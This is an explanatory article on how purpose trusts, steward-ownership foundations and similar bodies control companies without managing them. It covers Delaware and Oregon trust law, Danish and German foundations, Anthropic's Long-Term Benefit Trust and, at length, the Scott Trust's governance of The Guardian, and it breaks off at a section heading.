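# Trusts that control a company without running it: the Scott Trust, steward-ownership foundations and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

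## Owning, controlling and managing a company

In most companies, the people who own the shares can replace the people who run the business. In fewer companies, a trust or foundation holds that power and uses it to protect a stated purpose, such as the independence of a newspaper or the survival of an engineering firm. The trustees or foundation directors choose some or all of the company's directors, and in some cases can refuse a sale or a change to the company's rules, but they do not manage the business. The Scott Trust has this role at The Guardian, and foundations have it at several of Denmark's largest companies. In 2023 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, created a similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

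### Shareholders, directors and managers

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on part of the company's profits. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors. The directors meet as a board, which appoints the chief executive, supervises the senior managers and can dismiss them. The managers run the business from day to day. In a small firm one person may hold all three roles, but the law still treats them separately.

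Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum* puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. According to the law textbook at Open Casebook, every other American state has an equivalent rule, and shareholders have no right to run daily operations themselves.

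Even a majority shareholder who wants to replace the chief executive ordinarily has to go through the board, if necessary by electing a different board. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery invalidates attempt of majority stockholder to appoint officers* (2015) describes a case in which a shareholder with a majority of the votes tried to appoint the company's officers directly. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, refused to allow it.

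Stockholders have strong powers over directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's own account of its structure, says that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Directors also owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, and some major transactions need the stockholders' consent as well as the board's approval. But directors do not take orders from stockholders. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) calls it a cardinal precept of Delaware law that directors, not stockholders, manage the company.

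A company can also issue more than one class of share, and most of the arrangements below depend on this. One class may carry ten votes per share and another only one. A class may also carry only votes or only a right to profits. The Delaware Code lets a charter give the holders of a single class the right to elect one or more directors on their own. The people who choose most of the board can therefore be entirely different from those who collect most of the profits.

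### Trusts, foundations and other forms

In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds legal title to property and must use it as the trust's terms require. The terms usually name the people who are to benefit, called beneficiaries. For example, a parent might leave money to a trustee to spend on the children's schooling. Many legal systems treat beneficiaries as essential. *Trust purposes*, a section of the District of Columbia Code, for instance, requires that a trust be for the benefit of its beneficiaries.

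A purpose trust has no beneficiaries. Its trustees hold property to achieve a stated aim. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a trust for a declared purpose is valid even without an identifiable beneficiary, and a person appointed in its terms may enforce it. If the property is shares, the trustees vote them to serve that purpose.

A foundation can achieve a similar result, but it is a legal entity in its own right, without owners or members, and its board must follow a charter that states the foundation's purpose. A foundation-owned company is a business in which a foundation holds a controlling share of the votes. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) uses Danish examples to describe the usual pattern. A founder near the end of his working life irrevocably gives his controlling stake to a new foundation and picks its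 first board. The board then generally chooses its own successors, making it self-perpetuating. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg, is an exception because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its whole board.

In Hansmann and Thomsen's view, the founder wants the company to keep running as he would have run it, without having to rely on descendants he will never meet. The drawback is that almost nobody outside the foundation can remove its directors. Denmark's regulator can replace them only for gross violations of the law or the charter, which do not include poor profits.

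Shareholders elect the board of a Delaware public benefit corporation, as they do in an ordinary Delaware company, but its directors must balance profit, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic took this form before it added its trust. It judged the form insufficient alone because it permits directors to weigh the public interest but gives the public no way to hold them to it. Directors who gave the public benefit very little weight would still answer only to shareholders.

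Steward-ownership is a looser term for arrangements that can use trusts, foundations or special shares. Votes stay with people who are committed to the company's purpose and cannot sell them for private gain. Cools and Bueken (2025), in *Steward Ownership Hybrid Structures Beyond Noble Purposes*, credit its two principles to the Purpose Foundation, which promotes the model. Purpose Economy's *Steward Ownership* describes these as self-determination, meaning control remains with people connected to the company and its mission, and purpose-orientation, meaning profits are a means to the mission. Anthropic fits this description only in part. Its trustees cannot profit from their votes, but its investors can take profits and sell their shares at a gain, as investors in any listed company can.

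### A company with 100 shares

A hypothetical map publisher, incorporated in Delaware, has 100 shares and seven directors. Its charter commits it to producing accurate maps at a price schools can afford. If all 100 shares were alike, anyone who held 51 could normally elect all seven directors and would collect 51% of whatever the company paid out to shareholders.

Now suppose the charter divides the shares differently. Investors hold 99 ordinary shares, which receive all the profits and elect three directors. A purpose trust holds one special share, which elects the other four directors, receives no profits and has no other vote. If the company pays out $9,900, each ordinary share receives $100. An investor with 60 ordinary shares collects $6,000 and can probably fill all three ordinary seats. If she buys the remaining 39 shares, she will collect the whole $9,900 but still elect only three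 of the seven directors.

The trustees can decide who sits in their four seats. Where one class of shares elects a director, the Delaware Code gives that class alone the vote on removing the director without cause, that is, without having to show misconduct. So the trustees can dismiss any of their four directors for no stated reason, and the investors cannot use their 99 votes to do the same. (This assumes that the directors' terms all end together. If the company staggers them, shareholders can normally remove a director only for cause.)

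The trustees can influence almost everything else they might care about, but they cannot decide it. Suppose the chief executive plans to triple the price of the school maps, and the trustees want her gone. They cannot dismiss her themselves, but they can put their case to the four directors they elected. Each director must judge what is good for the company, and may conclude that the chief executive is right. The trustees can then replace the directors who disagree with them and wait for the new board to vote.

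Even then, the trustees' majority is narrow. A Delaware board normally acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting, provided that a majority of the whole board attends. If the three investor directors side with the chief executive against a motion, it passes only if all four directors chosen by the trustees attend and vote for it. If one of the four is absent, the vote is tied three to three and the motion fails. If one changes sides, it fails by four to three.

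Power is divided differently in a sale of the company. Suppose a rival proposes a merger that needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. The four directors the trustees chose can vote it down, so the trustees have a good chance of stopping it if they chose well. The trustees cannot force a merger on the investors, because their share carries no vote on it. They also cannot stop an investor from selling her ordinary shares to the rival, which would then be entitled to most of the profits and could fill the three ordinary seats.

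The trustees cannot take a dividend, appoint or remove the directors in the three ordinary seats, sign a contract, or order the printing of a map. They may not even be able to protect their own power. The charter might contain an override, a rule that lets the holders of, say, 80 ordinary shares cancel the special share's rights. The trustees would then keep their power only as long as the holders of at least 20 of the 99 ordinary shares withheld their support for cancelling it. Anthropic's trust began with an override. The company's original account describes "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

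Anthropic divides its board seats in the same way as the map publisher. Its trust holds one Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. When the company went public in November 2026, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, by Anthropic's (2026) count, but acquired no vote on those four seats. They do not control the ordinary votes either, because another share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The limit on dismissing managers also applies at Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found that the company's share-offering documents give the trust no direct power to remove the chief executive.

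### Four kinds of controlling body

The special share in the example is one of several designs. Trusts and foundations that control companies differ mainly in how many votes they hold and whether those votes carry a right to profits.

- A sole owner, such as the Scott Trust, holds all the shares and therefore has every vote and a claim on all the profits.
- A majority voter, such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, holds most of the votes in a company but shares its profits with outside investors.
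- A holder of votes without profits, such as the trustee partnership at Bosch or Anthropic's trust, helps to choose the people in charge and has no financial stake in how well they do.
- A holder of a veto only, such as the Reuters Founders Share Company, can block certain decisions but leaves the choice of directors to other shareholders.

A reserved matter is a decision that managers may not take without the controlling body's consent. A veto share, or golden share, is a share of little or no economic value that lets its holder block a list of such decisions. A veto is simple to use, since the holder only has to refuse, but it covers only the decisions on the list. If the map publisher's trustees had held a veto over mergers instead of their four seats, they could certainly have blocked a merger with the rival, but they could have done nothing about the price of school maps. An appointment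 power is the right to choose and remove directors or another key officer, such as an editor. It lets its holder influence many more decisions, but the holder has to find the right people and then rely on them.

A trust that is a company's sole owner is directly affected by its losses, because the company funds the trust's purpose. A trust with no claim on profits has less reason to tolerate harmful but profitable conduct. It also has no dividends to pay for its own staff, so it may have to ask for help from the company it is supposed to check.

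### Too close and too far

In all of these bodies, trustees who sit in on every decision become a second set of managers, with the managers' loyalties and blind spots, but trustees who stay away may not learn of a problem until it is too late to act.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) introduced the term "managerial distance" for roughly how far a foundation's board stands apart from the affairs of its company, and tried to measure it. At one extreme, the same people sit on both boards and the foundation has no staff or office, so the directors are supervising themselves. At the other, the boards have no members in common and the foundation works from its own premises. They argue that distance helps up to a point, because a separate board is harder for managers to win over and less prone to groupthink. Past that point the board knows too little, and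 they suggest that a Danish company would probably not do well under a foundation board that lived and met in Tahiti.

In Hansmann and Thomsen's data on 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, profits were highest where the foundation's board and the company's board overlapped slightly, with up to a quarter of the foundation's board also sitting on the company's. On a typical foundation board of six, that is one person, perhaps two. Hansmann and Thomsen thought some of the differences in profit were too large to be explained by the distance between foundation and company alone. The result also needs care when applied to a purpose trust, because the study measured profits, and a newspaper that gradually loses its independence or a laboratory that cuts back on safety testing may still be very profitable.

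The map publisher's trustees are badly placed to notice that sort of change. The managers know first, and the directors learn of it largely from the managers' reports, which the Delaware Code allows them to rely on in good faith. The trustees don't sit on the board, so they hear only what the directors choose to pass on, unless they have a right to ask for more. Anthropic's trustees have such a right in the version of the trust that its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. This right is most useful to trustees who already suspect something, since they have to know what to ask for.

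## How a trust can hold shares for a purpose, and who can enforce it

Trustees may ignore a problem they know about, so someone else needs the legal right to make them act. In an ordinary trust the beneficiaries have that right, because the trustees hold the property for them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so most purpose trusts are invalid under English law, and American states had to pass statutes before founders could safely use one to control a company.

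### The beneficiary principle

The leading case is Morice v Bishop of Durham, decided in England in 1804 and again on appeal in 1805. A woman had left money to the bishop to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he thought best. The bishop was willing to do so, but the judge, Sir William Grant, held that the trust was void. If the bishop spent the money badly, nobody would have the right to complain to a court, so he would in practice be its owner. Even if somebody could complain, a court could hardly decide whether a particular payment was benevolent enough. The money went to the woman's relatives. Under what lawyers call the beneficiary principle, a trust needs someone who can enforce it.

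In 1952 the High Court applied the principle to a newspaper trust in Re Astor's Settlement Trusts. The Astor family had put almost all the shares in the company behind The Observer, a London Sunday paper, into a trust whose aims included good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court held that the trust was void because nobody could enforce it and because its aims were too vague for a court to apply.

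Charities are exempt from the principle because a public authority can sue on the public's behalf. Gary (2025), in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, traces the exception to an English statute of 1601 and explains that the state enforces charitable trusts because the public benefits from them. In most American states the attorney general does this. In 2002, for example, Pennsylvania's attorney general obtained an injunction against the sale of the chocolate maker Hershey, which a charitable trust controls.

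But the legal meaning of charity is narrow. Gary's example is a gift of a little money to every child in a school, to buy sweets on the last day of term. The gift is kind, but it isn't charitable, because it doesn't relieve poverty or educate anyone. Keeping an engineering firm independent usually isn't charitable either.

The courts tolerated a few other exceptions, mostly for the care of graves and animals or the saying of masses. A willing trustee could carry out such a trust, but nobody could make him. If he did nothing, the dead person's heirs could reclaim the money. That would be a poor basis for controlling a company, since the trustees could stop pursuing the purpose.

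The court went a little further in Re Denley's Trust Deed (1968), upholding a trust that held land as a sports ground, mainly for a company's employees. It did so because the employees gained enough from the trust to enforce it in court themselves, and because the trust would end within the period the law allowed. A trust to run a canteen for a newspaper's staff might pass the same test. A trust for the independence of newspapers probably would not, because its benefits are spread across millions of readers, none of whom has much more claim to enforce it than any other. The time limit is also an obstacle for a founder who wants permanence, and it helps to explain why the Scott Trust became a company in 2008.

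### Appointing an enforcer

American legislatures dealt with the problem by letting the founder name an enforcer, who can go to court in the beneficiaries' place. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, takes this approach for purpose trusts, but its drafters were thinking of graves and small gifts. The code suggests a 21-year limit on these trusts and lets a court take out any money the purpose does not need. A New York court used a similar power to cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million. Gary points out that the managers of a business would be nervous about giving a judge that power over the company's assets.

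Delaware removed both restrictions. Its purpose trust statute, 12 Del. C. § 3556, allows a trust for any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain, and sets no time limit. If the trust's terms name no enforcer, or if the last one can no longer serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Before a 2025 amendment, the Delaware Code also let a person with an interest in the purpose "other than a general public interest" ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. A school that depended on the map publisher's maps might have qualified, but a citizen who merely liked accurate maps would not have.

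A founder can also sue to enforce the trust, under a separate section of the Delaware Code (2025), and can designate others to do so, including people not yet born. This matters for a trust with no end date, which can outlast everyone the founder knows. The founder must still describe future enforcers well enough for a court to identify them.

The Delaware General Assembly rewrote the purpose-trust section in 2025 and gave enforcers a larger role. An enforcer can now take part in out-of-court settlements and in agreed changes to the trust, unless its terms provide otherwise. *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), by the Delaware law firm Morris Nichols, presents this as a way to save the time and expense of a court case. The change also makes the choice of enforcer more important, because an enforcer who is too friendly with the trustees could previously do harm mainly by staying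 silent, but can now also agree to changes that weaken the purpose.

Beneficiaries have a reason to watch their trustees because they lose money if the trustees misbehave, but an enforcer may lose nothing. An enforcer also needs information, a way to pay for lawyers, and enough independence to use them. Gary doubts that a bank would be the ideal overseer of a business, and notes that a single individual will eventually have to be replaced and may not reflect the wishes of everyone with a stake in the business. South Dakota law entitles enforcers to pay unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. But it doesn't require a purpose trust to provide reports or accounts unless a court orders them, so an enforcer could be well paid and still have little information about what the trustees are doing.

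Founders can also let people who already have a financial interest enforce the trust. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained that the company and certain long-standing stockholders could enforce its original trust. Such people can afford to sue, but they may be less eager to do so when the purpose conflicts with their profits.

Even a determined enforcer has limited powers. He can ask a court to make trustees follow the trust's terms, or to replace trustees who refuse. He generally cannot sue just because he thinks he would have chosen better directors. An enforcer would have a strong case if the map publisher's trustees took money from a rival in return for their votes, but he would probably lose if the trustees honestly believed that a higher price would pay for better maps.

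### Oregon's stewardship trust

Oregon designed its law specifically for trusts that hold businesses. The founders of Organically Grown Company, an organic produce distributor with about 200 employees, were approaching retirement and feared that a buyer would abandon the company's mission. In 2018 they created a trust under Delaware law, because the Oregon statute *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* limited ordinary purpose trusts to 90 years. Natalie Reitman-White, a company executive, then suggested an Oregon law so that other firms could use local trustees. Gary, a law professor, helped draft it, and the legislature passed it in 2019.

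Under Oregon Revised Statutes' *Stewardship trust*, ORS 130.193, the purpose must be a business purpose, but it can include aims other than profit. The trust can last for ever if its terms provide for that. The law divides control among three parties, and nobody may serve in more than one of these roles:

- A trustee holds legal title to the shares. The trustee follows the committee's directions unless they are plainly contrary to the trust's terms or the trustee knows they would be a serious breach of duty.
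- A stewardship committee of at least three people votes the shares, and so chooses the company's directors.
- One or more enforcers protect the purpose. They have the same right to information as a beneficiary would, and the committee must report to them at least once a year.

Every committee member and every enforcer must agree to change or end the trust, unless its terms provide otherwise. Other default rules weaken this protection. Suppose a stewardship trust controls the map publisher, with a committee of three and one enforcer, and two committee members want to drop the promise of affordable school maps. They can't amend the trust while the third member or the enforcer objects, but they can remove both. They can remove the third member by a unanimous vote of the other members, and the enforcer, with or without cause, by a simple majority.

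They must give the enforcer notice first, which may leave time to go to court. More importantly, the law does not let them pick the replacements. If the trust's terms set no process, a court names the new enforcer, and the enforcer or the court fills the empty committee seat. The two rebels would then need the replacements' consent. A founder who lets the committee choose both replacements under the trust's terms would remove this obstacle, perhaps unintentionally.

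The trustee is a weaker safeguard because it is liable only for wilful misconduct. It should refuse an order that plainly defies the purpose, but a professional trust company that is unsure whether an order does so faces little risk of liability if it obeys.

### Danish and German foundations

The Danish Act on Commercial Foundations, in force since 2015, covers foundations that run a business or control a company that does. A public regulator, the Danish Business Authority, supervises each foundation's board, so the founder does not have to find an enforcer. The board must also report each year on how it follows a set of governance recommendations and explain any it does not follow.

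A foundation's board can't rewrite the charter alone, even if its directors choose their own successors. It needs the authority's approval, and the authority is generally reluctant to approve a new purpose unless the old one has become impossible or clearly unsuitable.

Germany has a similar system, but each of its states has its own supervisory authority. A foundation comes into existence only when the authority recognises it. Since 2023 the national Civil Code has set common rules for changing a charter, with stricter conditions for more important changes. A foundation may replace its purpose if it can no longer fulfil the old one in a lasting way. It may adapt the purpose if circumstances have changed substantially. Smaller changes need only help the foundation do its work. Its bodies must take account of the founder's wishes, and every change needs the authority's approval. Most German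 lawyers think a foundation may not exist merely to preserve its own company, so it needs another purpose, such as supporting research or a family.

A public supervisor does not retire, and the foundation's directors cannot dismiss it. But it usually supervises from a distance, checking whether directors have obeyed the law and the charter, and a private enforcer could know the business much better. In both countries, people generally cannot sue a foundation just because they care about its purpose, and even those who hope to receive its grants usually have no right to them.

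### Who can sue, change the purpose or end the arrangement

The four forms give different people the last word:

| Form | Who can enforce the purpose | Who can change it | What happens if it becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware purpose trust | The enforcer, the founder, or someone the founder designates | Those whom the terms allow; the enforcer can also join in agreed changes | The Court of Chancery changes or ends the trust, unless the terms direct otherwise |
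| Oregon stewardship trust | The enforcers | All committee members and all enforcers, unless the terms provide otherwise | The same people can rewrite or end the trust |
| Danish commercial foundation | The Danish Business Authority | The board, with the authority's approval | The board asks the authority to approve a new purpose or dissolution |
| German foundation | The state's foundation authority | The foundation's bodies, on limited grounds and with the authority's approval | The foundation adopts a new purpose or dissolves; the authority steps in if its bodies fail to act |

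The Delaware Code (2023) requires a court that changes or ends a failed trust to direct the property in a way consistent with the founder's purposes. The trust's terms can override this, for example by sending the property to a named charity. In Oregon, when a trust ends, its property goes where its terms direct, and a court decides only if the terms leave a gap. The assets of a dissolved German foundation go to the recipient named in its charter or, if the charter names none, normally to the state.

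A business purpose rarely becomes impossible to carry out; more often, it becomes outdated. If schools stopped using paper maps, the map publisher could still print them at a loss until its money ran out. An Oregon committee and its enforcer could quickly switch to digital maps if they all agreed. The directors of a German foundation would have to persuade the authority that circumstances had changed enough. In Delaware, the answer would depend heavily on what the founder wrote. If the founder had written "accurate maps" without specifying "printed", the purpose would already cover digital maps.

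### Germany's proposed company with locked assets

Setting up a foundation is often too expensive for a small firm. German campaigners have therefore asked for a new type of company, the Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen, whose members could run it but never take out its profits. The previous government listed the idea as item 37 of 41 in a 2024 growth plan, according to Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2026), a think tank that opposes the idea. The present coalition promised in 2025 to introduce this type of company.

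In February 2026 Germany's justice and finance ministries set out their plan for a company with locked assets in *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen*. The company would have to keep all its profits. Members could not sell their membership or leave it to their children, and on leaving they would get back at most what they had paid in. They could never vote to lift the lock on the assets or convert the firm into an ordinary German company. If the company closed, any money left after paying its creditors and departing members would go to another company of the same kind or to the state.

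The ministries want an auditing association, of the kind that already checks German cooperatives, to examine the company every year or two and enforce the asset lock. This solves part of the enforcement problem, because an auditor can tell whether money has left a company much more easily than whether a newspaper has kept its independence. But the association would not check whether the company was doing any good.

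The plan also bans bonuses linked to the company's success and loans whose return depends on its profits, since either could be used to extract those profits. The Green party's members of parliament think this goes too far. In July 2026, Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues (2026), in *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen*, asked the government to produce a bill quickly and to allow such loans. They argue that the loans would not threaten control of the company, because investors can share in its success without gaining votes. They also oppose the ministries' proposal for a recurring tax in place of inheritance tax.

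The new form was still only a plan in early November 2026, according to *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmen sorgt für Kritik* in the transport trade publication VerkehrsRundschau. The federal parliament had scheduled a debate for 14 October on a separate bill to modernise cooperatives, but Deutscher Bundestag's *Regierung plant Modernisierung des Genossenschaftsrechts* (2026) did not mention the new form among that bill's contents.

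### Rule by the dead, or by the self-chosen

A founder who ties up a company forever makes decisions for people he will never meet. English judges developed the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a person can tie up property, partly because of this concern. Delaware has abolished that rule for trusts that hold company shares. A second concern is that the trustees may answer to nobody except successors they choose.

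German critics have revived the objection. In *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), the German bar association, Deutscher Anwaltverein, warns that an eternal guarantee is dangerous and that capital and companies may not reach the owners who would use them best. In a harsher press release, Stiftung Marktwirtschaft predicts tied-up or even "dead" capital and a country of administrators.

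A trust's purpose can prevent it from selling to a better owner. Suppose another publisher could make the same maps at half the price and offered to buy the company. Trustees bound to keep it independent would have to refuse, even though the schools would be better off, while trustees bound to provide affordable maps could accept. The founder's choice of purpose therefore matters a great deal, and founders who care about their firm's survival may be tempted to choose badly by making independence the purpose.

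Defenders of steward-ownership reply first that nobody has to use these forms. Beck and colleagues describe the new German company as an extra option for owners, and they cite a survey of 417 mid-sized family firms in which 42% could imagine using it. This is a good answer to the complaint that the state is imposing a model on business, but a weaker one to the original objection, because the founder makes the choice for the people who run the company 80 years later.

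Their better reply is that a founder can make some things permanent and leave others open to change. Beck and colleagues want the law to lock a company's assets permanently but let it change its goals and lines of business as the world changes. The living would then run the company but couldn't take its wealth for themselves. The ministries are also considering letting founders add other unchangeable rules, for instance on whether the company may ever be sold, which would leave the living less freedom.

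Gary defends permanence because future owners can turn a benefit corporation back into an ordinary company. A founder who wants a lasting mission therefore needs something they cannot undo. Gary accepts that circumstances change, and Oregon's unanimous amendment rule is meant to allow for that. But the rule gives the founder's power over the purpose to the committee and the enforcers. If they choose their own successors, the trust can adapt after the founder's death only by letting a self-chosen group rewrite his purpose.

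At Organically Grown Company, employees, farmers, customers, investors and community allies each elect members of the committee that controls the company, so the committee's members do not simply choose one another. To vote, an employee needs three years' service and must pass a written test on the company's purpose and governance. The company's board or the committee must also approve each employee, which gives the people in charge some control over who can vote them out.

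## How the Scott Trust is built and what it decides

The Scott Trust's directors choose their own successors, with no electorate like the employees and farmers who vote at Organically Grown Company. They control The Guardian, the British newspaper and website, through a company that owns all of the paper's publisher. The Scott Trust began as a trust in 1936 but has been a limited company since 2008. Its board appoints The Guardian's editor, approves the budget and can refuse a sale of the paper, but it has no say in what the paper publishes.

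### From a family's shares to a permanent company

The Guardian began in 1821 as the Manchester Guardian. C. P. Scott edited it for 57 years and bought it in 1907, pledging to run it for public benefit. Elizabeth Forgan, then chair of the Scott Trust, described what followed in her evidence to the Leveson Inquiry into the British press (*Witness Statement of Dame Elizabeth Forgan OBE*, 2011). C. P. Scott and his son Edward died in quick succession. If another son, John Russell Scott, died too, his heirs might have to sell the paper to pay death duties, a tax on what a person owned at death. To prevent this, and to protect the paper's liberal editorial line from future proprietors, he renounced the family's whole financial interest in 1936 and put all his shares into a trust.

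Gavin Simonds, a lawyer who later became Lord Chancellor, warned Scott that his plan was "very repugnant to the law of England", according to the biographical article *John Russell Scott*. Forgan calls the result a discretionary trust, in which trustees normally decide which of a group of possible beneficiaries receive anything. The existence of possible beneficiaries probably protected the trust from the beneficiary principle, which defeated the Astor family's newspaper trust 16 years later.

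By 1948 lawyers had advised that the paper might still face death duties when Scott died. The beneficiaries of the first trust handed the shares to new trustees, and the Scott family lost its power to appoint trustees. From then on the trustees chose new members themselves. Scott died the following year.

The second trust lasted 60 years. *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years* (Ponsford, 2008) reported that the trustees gave two reasons for replacing it with a limited company. A non-charitable trust has a finite life and a company does not, and a future change in inheritance tax could in theory have threatened the paper's independence. The trustees became the new company's directors and held all its shares. Its constitution bans dividends, and if the company closes, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose.

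The trustees also announced that nobody could alter the core purpose, because it was now part of the company's constitution. This is probably too strong. Under the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can normally change a British company's articles, its internal rules, with 75% of the votes. A company can entrench an article by setting a harder test, but the shareholders can still change it if they all agree. If the core purpose is entrenched and the directors still hold all the shares, as the former trustees did in 2008, they could probably still change it, but only unanimously.

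The purpose therefore became permanent, but no outside body was given the job of protecting it. The directors must act in a way they reasonably believe, in good faith, to be consistent with the purpose, which leaves them a lot of discretion. No regulator supervises them as the Danish Business Authority supervises a foundation's board. Readers own no shares, so they would have little chance of taking the directors to court for neglecting the purpose.

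### The purpose clause and the three companies

The Scott Trust's Governance Framework, which its board approved in February 2024, sets out how power is divided (Scott Trust, 2024). It repeats the purpose clause from the company's constitution, which makes the core purpose to secure "the financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". A subsidiary purpose is to promote press freedom and liberal journalism in Britain and elsewhere, as far as that is consistent with the core purpose. The directors must also have regard to how their predecessors pursued the core purpose. The 1936 deed similarly required the company to carry on as nearly as possible "upon the same principles" as before. Forgan described this as the only instruction the Scott Trust gives a new editor.

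The clause protects only The Guardian by name. It does not mention The Observer, a Sunday paper that the group bought in 1993, so the directors could sell that paper without abandoning their core purpose. It also does not mention print, so they could presumably close the printed edition if they thought The Guardian would be more secure without it. But the clause makes it hard to justify selling The Guardian itself, even to a richer publisher, because a buyer who rescued the paper's finances might end its independence.

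Three companies share the work:

- Scott Trust Limited owns all the shares in the other two and stays out of day-to-day operations.
- Guardian Media Group (GMG) publishes The Guardian through a subsidiary. It had revenue of £275.9 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), and its operating business used up £24.3 million more cash than it brought in.
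- The Scott Trust Endowment Limited looks after the investments that cover such shortfalls. They were worth about £1.25 billion in March 2025, enough to pay for a shortfall of that size for about 50 years even if they earned nothing.

The third and newest company separates the management of the investments from the management of GMG, according to its chair in a report by the Scott Trust Endowment (2025). Before that, a committee of the Scott Trust oversaw the investments and recommended how much funding to provide. In the year to April 2022, the committee had more directors from GMG, which needed the money, than from its owner, the Scott Trust. The Trust's *Corporate governance* statement for that year lists three non-executive directors of GMG (directors who are not managers), two Scott Trust directors and two outsiders.

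Under the framework, up to two of GMG's non-executive directors can attend the endowment company's board meetings, but they can't vote. The voting directors are members of the Scott Trust's board, up to three outsiders, and the chief investment officer. They must advise the Scott Trust on how each request for extra money would affect the fund in the long term. The Scott Trust's board then decides whether to pay.

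### Who decides what

The framework divides the main decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing the editor | Scott Trust board | The framework names nobody else |
| Appointing the chair of GMG | Scott Trust board | The Scott Trust's nominations committee, with two GMG non-executives, makes recommendations |
| Appointing the chief executive of GMG | GMG board | GMG's nominations committee advises; the board consults the Scott Trust's chair and the editor |
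| Annual budget and three-year plan | Scott Trust board gives final approval | The chief executive and the editor prepare them; the GMG board approves them first |
| Funding from the endowment | Scott Trust board | The endowment company advises |
| The editor's salary | Scott Trust board | The GMG remuneration committee can make recommendations |
| The chief executive's salary | GMG board | The board consults the Scott Trust's chair |
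| Sale, merger or change of business model | Scott Trust board, by 75% of its directors | GMG directors can argue their case |
| What The Guardian publishes | The editor | The editor warns the Scott Trust's chair of serious risks to the paper's reputation |

As GMG's only shareholder, the Scott Trust can appoint and remove every GMG director, though it does not appoint the chief executive. The map publisher's trustees controlled only a majority of the board seats. If the two boards cannot settle a disagreement, the Scott Trust decides.

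The Scott Trust has more regular influence through the budget. After GMG's board approves a budget, the Scott Trust examines how it would affect the quality of the journalism and The Guardian's long-term survival. Both boards must consent to any material change to an approved budget. A board with this power could affect the journalism without discussing individual articles, for instance by refusing to fund foreign reporters. The editor has some protection, because she helps to write the budget and GMG's board must take particular account of her views on what good journalism costs.

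The Scott Trust has no role in editorial decisions. According to Forgan, its directors do not discuss the paper's editorial or political line, and under the framework, even the committee that oversees reputation has no part in editorial decisions. In a letter published in September 2024, the chair of the Scott Trust (2024) repeated that the editor decides what the paper says and how.

Forgan argued that dismissal is essentially the only way the board can discipline an editor, and that this deters directors from interfering. A director who dislikes an article can't order a correction or demand a softer headline. He would have to persuade the board that the editor had seriously broken her promise to continue the paper in the same spirit. Forgan thought this a great strength for an editor pursuing difficult stories. The arrangement also means the board can do little about a real problem that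 doesn't justify dismissal.

Today the board also has milder forms of influence. It sets the editor's salary, which can affect her conduct unless the board is determined never to use pay as a signal. She received £602,000 in the year to March 2025. Once a year she leads a discussion of her objectives and how the past year went. In 2011, when Alan Rusbridger was editor, Forgan described a similar meeting at which he reviewed his performance against benchmarks he had set himself.

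Forgan explained that the editor could also, as a last resort, appeal to the Scott Trust over the head of GMG's board. She added that the editor might not win, and that such an appeal would probably mean the Trust had failed. She saw the main tension as between paying for good journalism now and keeping enough money for the paper to survive later. Because there are no outside shareholders seeking dividends, both the editor and the business side can claim to be protecting The Guardian.

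### The 75% rule

Three kinds of change by any company in the group are reserved matters for the Scott Trust:

- selling all or a significant part of The Guardian, or stopping any significant business activity;
- merging with another company, or significantly restructuring GMG or its newspaper subsidiary;
- materially changing The Guardian's business or financial model.

The third would probably cover a decision to put the whole website behind a paywall, since The Guardian lets people read it for free and asks those who can afford it to pay.

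The company's articles require 75% of the Scott Trust's directors to approve any of these changes. The board had twelve directors in March 2025, so nine had to approve a sale of The Guardian and any four could block one.

The articles allow a board of eight to 18 directors, though the framework treats twelve as the normal maximum. If one of the twelve left, nine directors would still have to approve a decision, because three-quarters of eleven is 8.25, but three could block it instead of four. On a board of eight, six would have to approve and three could block. On a board of 18, 14 would have to approve and five could block.

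These figures assume that the rule counts every director, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The framework leaves open whether the 75% applies to all the directors or only to those who vote. If only votes counted and eight of the twelve directors voted, six people, or half the board, could approve the sale.

On either reading, a fairly small minority can keep The Guardian as it is. This protects the paper from a board tempted by a high price or frightened by a bad year. It could also let four directors preserve a business model that the other eight believe is failing, although the eight might have enough votes to make smaller changes.

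### How the board renews itself

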